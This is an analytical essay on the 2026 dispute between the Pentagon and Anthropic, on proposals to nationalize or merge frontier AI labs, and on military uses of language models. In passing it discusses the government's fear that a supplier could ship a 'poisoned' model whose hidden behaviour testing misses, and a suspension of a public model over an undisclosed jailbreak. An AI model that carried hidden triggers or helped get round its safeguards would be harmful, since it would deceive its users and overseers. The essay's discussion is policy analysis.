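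Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

Hegseth ordered the designation about an hour later and declared that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that ban, a shipyard that used Claude only for its accounts would have had to give up either Claude or its navy contracts. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it.

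The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March. Its author was Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research head, who had been negotiating with Amodei. Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later. CTV News reported that Anthropic was the first American company publicly to receive such a designation. The company got the letter on 4 March. That day Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here", two days after he had described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

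The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. By then, the broader announcement had already done damage. The government's personnel office had blocked Claude on the day of the posts, and the Treasury and State Department were cutting it off too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

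### What the rival labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected two principles close to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. xAI had accepted the same "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google signed a deal in the spring, reportedly on similar terms.

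In a memo to employees, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater".

The two companies' limits cover nearly the same subjects, but they may differ in who decides borderline cases. If a contract forbids surveillance only where the law already does, government lawyers will usually interpret the limit, and Congress or the Pentagon can loosen it by changing the rules. Anthropic's version would let the company object to a use even if every government lawyer had approved it. OpenAI could answer that a lab with engineers and safeguards inside the system has more influence than one the Pentagon has expelled. That is a reasonable bet, but outsiders can't check how restrictive the safeguards are.

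Some employees of the companies that gained from Anthropic's exclusion took its side. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of their technology. They were a tiny fraction of the industry's workforce, and their protest didn't stop the deals. It was still a warning to the labs' managers, who compete hard for researchers and can't easily replace the best ones.

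### Two courts, two laws

On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington because Hegseth had relied on both supply-chain laws: the 2010 provision for sensitive military systems and the broader 2018 act. Challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Lin in California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an armed conflict.

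The final rulings split the same way. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the appeals court distinguished its case from Judge Lin's.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 provision | The 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the government need to show hostile intent? | Yes | No |
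| Did it punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over the contract |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond beforehand? | Yes | No, a later chance was enough |
| Did the Pentagon properly consider milder measures? | No | Yes, and it could choose a "clean break" |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |

The courts differ over intent mainly because of how the laws are worded. The 2018 act covers a supplier who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, though he accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label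 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

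Henderson's reading seems to me to better describe what Congress was worried about. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could make them all potential supply-chain risks. According to National Law Review, that reading could even cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The majority can reply that officials must still find a significant risk and rule out milder measures, but these requirements give a supplier little protection if a court defers heavily to officials on both.

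The two courts disagree more directly about speech, because they examined largely the same events. Judge Lin relied on timing and on the officials' words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael complained in his assessment of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy, and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. In the court's view, Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term led to its exclusion.

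Both explanations are probably partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon removed Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told thousands of contractors to end unrelated business with the company. The government conceded in the California case that no statute allowed that order.

### The fear of sabotage

The government changed its account of the danger during the litigation. Michael first declared that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. After the company submitted evidence that it could do neither, he dropped the claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of the model.

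Judge Lin thought that any AI supplier could do the same. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before operational use. Testing is good at finding ordinary refusals but much less reliable at finding behaviour that a developer has designed to appear only in rare circumstances, so the Pentagon's concern wasn't absurd. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity may justify stricter testing of every supplier, but it is a poor reason to single out the one that openly stated its limits.

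The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, its vulnerability-finding model. Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials on 17 April, six weeks after the designation. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly uses Mythos. This cooperation makes it harder to believe that officials seriously expected sabotage, though they may have judged that the model's abilities were worth the risk.

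### Where the case stands

The two rulings leave the government with a narrower ban than it announced. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's decision does not bar other federal agencies from buying it. Contractors may also use it for unrelated business. In practice, the line between Pentagon work and other business is unclear, because a company may run the same accounting or personnel software across all its contracts. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid working out which uses are allowed.

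On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

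Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent makes a rehearing more plausible. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear its appeal.

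### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's values. People who admire its stand on surveillance might object to a supplier that refused to help defend an ally its chief executive disliked.

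Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell something is different from commanding the buyer. The company told the Pentagon in advance which uses it would not support, and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. An elected government could then choose a different model without threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A supplier isn't really free to refuse a customer who can impose a loss like that in response.

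I find Anthropic's objection to the punishment more persuasive than its position on the contract. The Pentagon is entitled to insist on terms that let it act without a company's approval, and to buy from another company if a lab won't agree. Switching was harder for it than for most customers because no other AI system was running in its classified cloud, but a six-month transition was a reasonable way to deal with that. The attempted boycott greatly increased the pressure on Anthropic while doing little for military readiness. Congress could settle the underlying question better than either side by passing a law on which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow.

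### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In June 2026 the government ordered a restriction on access to it, which lasted roughly 18 days. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. The government gave no public evidence or details, according to The Cairo Review.

Press reports suggested that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had alerted US officials to the possible weakness. AWS hosts and sells access to Anthropic's models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so AWS had commercial reasons to avoid a suspension. If the reports are correct, that makes its warning somewhat more credible. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

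The public can't tell who was right about the jailbreak. A trick that produces a few forbidden answers is much less serious than one that gives any user most of Mythos 5's hacking ability. The government had some reason for caution, because the safeguards helped separate the public model from abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. But people regularly get around the safeguards of public models, so if any jailbreak justified a suspension, officials could stop almost any release.

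It is also unclear what authority the government used, since the June executive order provided only for voluntary cooperation. The Cairo Review infers that several agencies took part, probably including the Commerce Department and parts of the intelligence community. Commerce could have acted quickly by sending an export-control letter, but that is only a guess, and such a letter would not ordinarily have stopped Americans from using the model in the United States.

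The episode gave a cloud provider influence over a decision that people usually think of as being between a lab and the state. A company that hosts a model may notice misuse before officials do, and it can cut off access if they ask. A government that wanted control over releases might therefore find it easier to pressure a few cloud providers than to supervise every lab. Such pressure would work less well for models whose weights anyone can download.

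### How much control did the government gain?

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic for months to accept all lawful uses of its models, but Anthropic did not agree. The Pentagon could exclude the company from military work, but it gained no power over how Anthropic trained its next model. The dispute therefore does not meet the strict definition of soft nationalization, which requires the state to overrule a lab on training or release. The Fable 5 restriction did meet that definition for a short time, because officials overruled a company that had already judged its model ready for the public.

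Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic waited 17 days between filing its California lawsuit and winning an injunction, almost as long as the Fable 5 restriction lasted. A temporary order can therefore achieve its purpose before a judge rules. The Pentagon's designation was meant to be permanent, which gave Anthropic more reason to fight it and the courts more time to examine it.

Competition helped the Pentagon too. OpenAI, xAI and Google could supply models on terms it liked, so it had less need to carry out the DPA threat and force Anthropic to change Claude. This weakens one common argument for expecting a takeover, since a government with several capable suppliers can often replace a reluctant one. The argument would be stronger if only one lab had the model the government needed, and officials seem to have seen Anthropic roughly that way when they wanted Mythos.

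The dispute is also an early but very limited test of jhallard's prediction about what happens when the government coerces a lab. In that thought experiment, a public fight with the government frightens investors and drives away senior researchers, until the lab loses its place at the frontier. Investors did not react that way in 2026. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and its shares went on sale in November at a much higher value. But Judge Lin's injunction had limited the damage for most of that period, and nobody had forced Anthropic's researchers to retrain Claude against their wishes. jhallard's scenario begins with that kind of order.

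The government did not give China as its reason for either intervention. In their posts of 27 February, Trump and Hegseth complained that a company was trying to dictate to the military and did not mention China. A government with no foreign rival might have made the same complaint. In the Fable 5 case, the government cited a jailbreak. The Cairo Review says officials may also have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been the main reason.

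Rivalry with China probably mattered indirectly, by making frontier models more valuable to the Pentagon and officials more nervous about losing them. But the most explicit argument about competition with China came from opponents of the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They warned that blacklisting Anthropic could cut off the government's access to advanced AI, including Mythos, while the United States was competing with China for technological leadership.

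## How laboratories would be merged, and whether the result would stay ahead

If the government merged the labs, it could no longer replace a reluctant supplier the way the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, because there would be no other American lab. Supporters of a merger mostly expect faster development in return, but whether they would get it depends partly on how the government carried out the merger.

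### Four ways to do it

The joint venture under defence contracts imagined in Situational Awareness would require the least coercion. Fortune's *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts* (2024) describes a small precedent. But companies that bid together keep their own researchers and still compete for other business. To train one frontier model together, they would have to share their best staff, chips and methods.

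For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a national project, because it knows about supercomputers, infrastructure and keeping nuclear technology secure. Most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day. The labs would therefore do the research, while the department supervised them and closely monitored security and the chain of command.

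Investors have already paid for the chips and will want a return. The Harrises suggest the project could sell any model it considers safe to sell and pass the profits to the labs' original investors, for instance in proportion to each lab's market value at the time of the merger. The government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

The labs might struggle to agree on that formula. At the two companies' valuations in autumn 2026, OpenAI's investors would get 44% of the profits from a merger with Anthropic. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 59% of their combined compute at the end of 2025.

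Alternatively, the president could move compute from the weaker labs to the strongest, as happens in *AI 2027*. Officials could redirect much of the labs' compute without seizing their data centres, by putting pressure on the few companies that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

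jhallard thinks the government would start more gently, by asking chip suppliers to change the order of deliveries or grid operators to favour a cooperative lab. Chip orders take months or years to have an effect. Handing over a working data centre might take weeks, provided the new lab can operate it. Research methods are harder to transfer than chips, because one lab's improvements may not fit another lab's models and much of the most valuable knowledge has never been written down.

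The government could also open its own laboratory and hire people away from the companies. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers could move immediately. If a contractor ran the laboratory, as at Los Alamos, it wouldn't be bound by civil-service pay scales. But money may not be enough. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard judged in early 2026 that it still hadn't caught back up with the top American labs. Many of the best researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and their colleagues. A national emergency might give a state laboratory a mission that attracts them, but otherwise it would probably just be another competitor.

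The fourth route is a monopoly on hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests in a footnote that the president could use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. The labs would stay in private hands but could no longer build the most advanced models. The paper acknowledges in the same footnote that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

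Taking the labs' compute would not be enough to create such a monopoly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. A new competitor could rent some of the rest. To prevent this, the government would also have to control the cloud companies and new chips as they arrived. That would end the race between American companies, but the race with China would continue because the government couldn't reach chips there.

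### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that it compares to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project and presents AI development as a race for global dominance.

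The programme is about using AI for science. The Energy Department is building a platform that joins its national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers are meant to use it to train specialized models for fields such as fusion and critical materials, and to run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses, sometimes in robotic laboratories. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Darío Gil, who leads the programme, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he said.

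The order does not let the government merge the labs, own them or decide what they release. It requires the department to write clear rules on the partners' intellectual property and trade secrets, which suggests that the partners are meant to stay separate businesses. The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

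The budget is also far too small for a frontier project. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The total is about 15% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft recommends about $468 million for Genesis. Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the programme (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

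The department spreads this money widely. It had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts that month's larger "phase II" awards at $159 million in total.

Genesis could still make a takeover easier for a future president who wanted a national project. Through it, the department that the Harrises would put in charge gets a secure platform, procedures for vetting outsiders and standard agreements with the leading labs.

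### The Manhattan Project in numbers

The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. The first test took place in July 1945, a little over three and a half years after the December 1941 decision to make a full-scale effort. In its most expensive year, the project used about 0.4% of American GDP, which Epoch AI equates to $122 billion today.

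American companies' investment in AI data centres, chips and networking reached about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). That is twice the Manhattan Project's peak share and about the same as NASA's at the height of the Apollo programme. A government project today would take over an industry that private investors already fund.

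Even during World War II, a project's size alone didn't require the government to run it. Situational Awareness points out that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and Boeing remained a private company.

The atomic bomb also had no commercial market, so its makers lost no customers by working in secret. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and a secret project would have to keep serving them or give up the revenue. There were no rival bomb companies to merge either. DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, had no bomb business to give up, and a physicist at Los Alamos couldn't leave for a better-paid job at a competitor.

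The bomb was also a single, clear product. Everyone could see whether it had exploded, and the 1945 design would still have been a devastating weapon ten years later. An AI project has no such endpoint, because its leaders have to judge progress by imperfect tests and need a better model within months.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project supports a merger in one respect. More than four-fifths of the project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The scientists needed industrial production on an enormous scale. Frontier labs need compute in much the same way, and a merger would pool the compute that is now divided among them.

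### What pooling compute would gain

The time a merger gains is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the leading lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a merger immediately multiplies it by *k*. Without the merger, the lab would take *t* years to reach the same amount, where *g*^*t* = *k*, so the merger gains *t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

In *AI 2027*, the merger raises the leader's share of the world's compute from a fifth to a half, so *k* is 2.5. If compute grows fivefold a year, the merger gains the leader 0.57 years, or about 7 months. Labs also improve their algorithms. If this triples what they get from each chip every year, their effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The same merger then gains only about 4 months, because the leader would have reached the same effective compute sooner without it.

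More recent figures support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's lab at 1 million and xAI at 0.62 million. Pooling all five would multiply OpenAI's compute by 3.5, which is close to its growth in each of 2024 and 2025, when it roughly quadrupled.

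| Merger | *k* | Yearly growth in compute | Time gained | Time gained if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a fifth to a half of world compute | 2.5 | 5 | 7 months | 4 months |
| The same, with slower growth | 2.5 | 2.25 | 14 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 4 | 6 months | 3 months |
| All five labs | 3.5 | 4 | 11 months | 6 months |

These figures are rough because DeepMind's compute could be between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects the slower growth rate, 2.25, for the world's total supply. The leading labs' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the total, but their share can't keep rising forever. Pooling will gain more time once their growth slows.

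For pooling alone, the formula gives an upper bound, because it assumes that the merged project gets every chip on the first day, that the chips work as well together as apart, and that only compute limits progress. But the labs use different kinds of chips in different places, and engineers would need time to adapt their software. Adding chips also can't speed up some research. Epoch AI notes that labs scale up through a series of smaller test runs, each of which takes time, and suggests this as one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. The formula also assumes that compute keeps growing as fast after the merger, though investors might be less willing to fund a project that the government controls.

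The calculation leaves out two possible gains. The labs would share research secrets that they now hide from each other, which might help a lot. The project could also stop serving customers, who used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Doubling research compute would gain another six months if compute grows fourfold a year, but the project would lose the revenue that pays for the next data centres.

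A national project could, in principle, get enough electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a project with Apollo-scale spending could carry out a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027. A single site for it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027.

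Pooling also produces only a one-time gain. If the merged project then progressed 20% more slowly than the separate labs would have, a seven-month gain would be gone after 35 months, or after 14 months if it progressed at half their speed.

### How coercion slows a lab

jhallard offers the most detailed account of how a takeover could cause such a slowdown. The story begins when the government forces a lab to retrain a model against its wishes. At first nobody notices much. Employees work fewer late nights, write more memos to protect themselves, and deliver the retrained model in twice the usual time.

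Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with the alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended and who disliked the order most. Managers have to reorganize their teams, which also delays work unrelated to the government. Investors begin to doubt a valuation of 25 times revenue, and the lab finds it harder to raise the billions it has promised to pay for compute.

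The government can't let the company fail, because its suppliers and investors include some of the largest firms in the country. It guarantees the lab's debts and in return demands board seats and more classified work. Only staff with security clearances may discuss the classified projects. Development slows further, and customers leave, taking their money and usage data with them, until the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

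Investors' reaction to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the financial step doubtful, but the earlier steps are more plausible. Managers who can order people to come to work still can't easily make them have good ideas.

In jhallard's scenario, unhappy researchers can join a competitor. If all the American labs merged, those researchers could only retire, move abroad or start a company with little hope of getting enough compute, so fewer would probably leave. But the project would also lose the benefits of competition. Frontier research involves large bets that nobody fully understands, such as OpenAI's early investment in reasoning models, and when there are several labs, one can benefit from another's mistake. jhallard expects a single state-backed champion to slow down for lack of rivals.

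Clearances could set back a national project even more than a single lab. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, longer than any of the gains in the table. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals and treats this as a security risk. A strict clearance rule would exclude many of the people whose work keeps the labs ahead. The Manhattan Project accepted more risk. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy.

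The Harrises would reply that speed is worthless without security. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so faster American research helps China too. They also want the project to actively delay China's progress, though they admit this could lead to escalation. Their evidence of this penetration comes largely from unnamed insiders, and they have redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't easily check the evidence.

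The disagreement depends largely on how much Chinese progress relies on stolen American work. If it relies heavily on theft, a slower but well-guarded project could increase the American lead. If companies such as DeepSeek mostly do their own research, every month lost to vetting and reorganization reduces the lead. jhallard put that lead at about seven months in early 2026, so a takeover that went badly could erase it within a year or two.

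### Waiting for automation

jhallard also gives a reason why all this might matter less in future. Employees can resist the government because labs can't replace them, but the labs are trying to automate as much of their research as possible. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure. One with 15 executives overseeing mostly automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to deal with executives, whom they can regulate, hold personally liable or have replaced. A patient government could wait until the researchers' departure no longer mattered and then take control with little damage. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the likeliest outcome in the long run.

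The labs' recent figures suggest that this process has begun but has far to go. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

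A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but people still lead about three-quarters of Anthropic's research. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of employees' power. If AI takes over the routine experiments and a few dozen people still decide which ones are worth doing, the company may depend on those people more than before. Losing a researcher who directs enough agents to do the work of ten people would also hurt the company more than losing one who does the work of one. Employees' leverage could rise for a while before it falls.

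Waiting also poses a problem for a government that fears China. Officials who think automated research will give the winner a decisive lead will want control before it arrives, while the labs still depend on people who can leave. A takeover would be easier afterward, but by then the most important models might already exist, and a company that had built them might have much less reason to give in.

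## Intelligence, logistics and weapons: how the military uses frontier models

By 2026 the American military was using frontier models on a large scale and buying them from private companies, whereas in the forecast soldiers and spies get them after the state has taken over the labs. The July 2025 contracts with four labs, worth up to $200 million each, were an early step. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question (CDAO, 2025).

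A general-purpose model can summarize a travel policy or intercepted messages, and the Pentagon wants to use it for both. These uses differ mainly in how much harm a mistake does and how likely someone is to notice it in time.

### Office work

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and xAI's models followed on 31 August. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude, but dropped it because of the dispute over Anthropic's limits on its use. All three chatbots are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, so staff use them outside the military's secret networks.

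The number of users grew very quickly, although officials don't always count the same thing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research head, said in June that AI use had risen from 80,000 people in December to 1.5 million "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). But CDAO describes a similar figure, 1.6 million, as everyone who had used GenAI.mil in its first six months, including anyone who tried it only once. Graham (2026) gives a more useful figure because it covers a short period. More than 2 million people used the site in one week in September, which is more than half of the 3.5 million people Michael counts as the Pentagon's workforce.

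Military staff mostly use GenAI.mil for ordinary work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked it for memos, slides and award recommendations, but that some complained of false answers and doubted that it was more than a commercial product with a military label. *Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil* (Edwards, 2026) reports that staff have also built more than 100,000 custom agents on the site.

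*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the site to write reports for the legislators who supervise them. An invented number in one of these reports could mislead legislators when they decide whether a weapons programme continues.

### Supplies and repairs

In military logistics, as in office work, information is spread across thousands of documents and databases that don't agree. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that logistics staff could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. The Pentagon has published no figures on how well these proposed uses work.

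The larger effort uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines military data on a shared map. The Pentagon built it for intelligence and targeting but is now adding data on supplies, unit readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, said the 2026 war with Iran had shown that planners needed a view of their munitions 90 days ahead.

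A workflow for managing ammunition supplies might begin with stock records, expected deliveries, messages from units and an estimate of how much they will fire. A language model reads the messages and puts the figures into a common format. Ordinary software then projects future stocks, and the model drafts a request to move ammunition from one theatre to another. An officer decides whether to send the request, and therefore which unit will have less ammunition.

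A force that has 1,200 interceptor missiles, fires 20 a day and receives 5 a day will run out in 80 days. If it fires 25 a day, it will run out in 60. No language model can remove the uncertainty about the firing rate, because the rate depends on what the enemy does. The model can also add errors, for instance by counting a shipment twice because it appears in both a transport message and a warehouse record, or by counting pallets as individual missiles. A planner who sees only the finished request may not notice either mistake.

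The Air Force uses a system called PANDA, built on software from C3 AI, to predict which aircraft parts will fail. C3 AI's contract ceiling rose to $450 million in 2025. PANDA relies mostly on statistical models trained on maintenance and sensor records, rather than on language models. A language model can help a mechanic search the manuals, but it is not obviously better than these statistical models at predicting when a part will break.

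Stanley acknowledged that logistics lags behind targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains back to the factories. He doubted that those supply chains could support a war lasting months or years.

### Intelligence analysis

Spy agencies collect far more than their staff can read or watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

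Two kinds of AI help with intelligence analysis. Computer-vision models, trained on labelled pictures, find vehicles and buildings in images. Language models search documents, answer questions about them and look for patterns in what the vision models have found. The frontier labs are needed mainly for the language models. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA) said in September that the agency wants AI to shorten analysis that now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

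Mistakes are harder to catch in an intelligence summary than in a travel form. If a model summarizes 4,000 messages and leaves out the one that contradicts the rest, the summary will still read well. An analyst could find the omission only by reading the messages, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Agencies can test a system on old cases where they know the answer, but an adversary who learns how it filters messages can write new ones to fool it.

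The models also have to run on networks cut off from the public internet. A joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA is working out how to do this safely for models from several labs, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the clearest case of the military wanting the newest model, because a model that finds vulnerabilities a month earlier gives the military an extra month to use that knowledge. The best official evidence comes from the Army's cyber commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who said in October that a task force formed in April was building a team of AI agents to run, defend or attack networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he said a human still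 checked all of the agents' work, but he expected to let them do more on their own as they proved reliable.

The evidence for the NSA's use of Mythos is more mixed. In *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), Axios relied on two unnamed sources and did not know what the agency did with the model. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its own report, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The Financial Times later reported that the use was offensive and that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers in the agency. But according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, it remained unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

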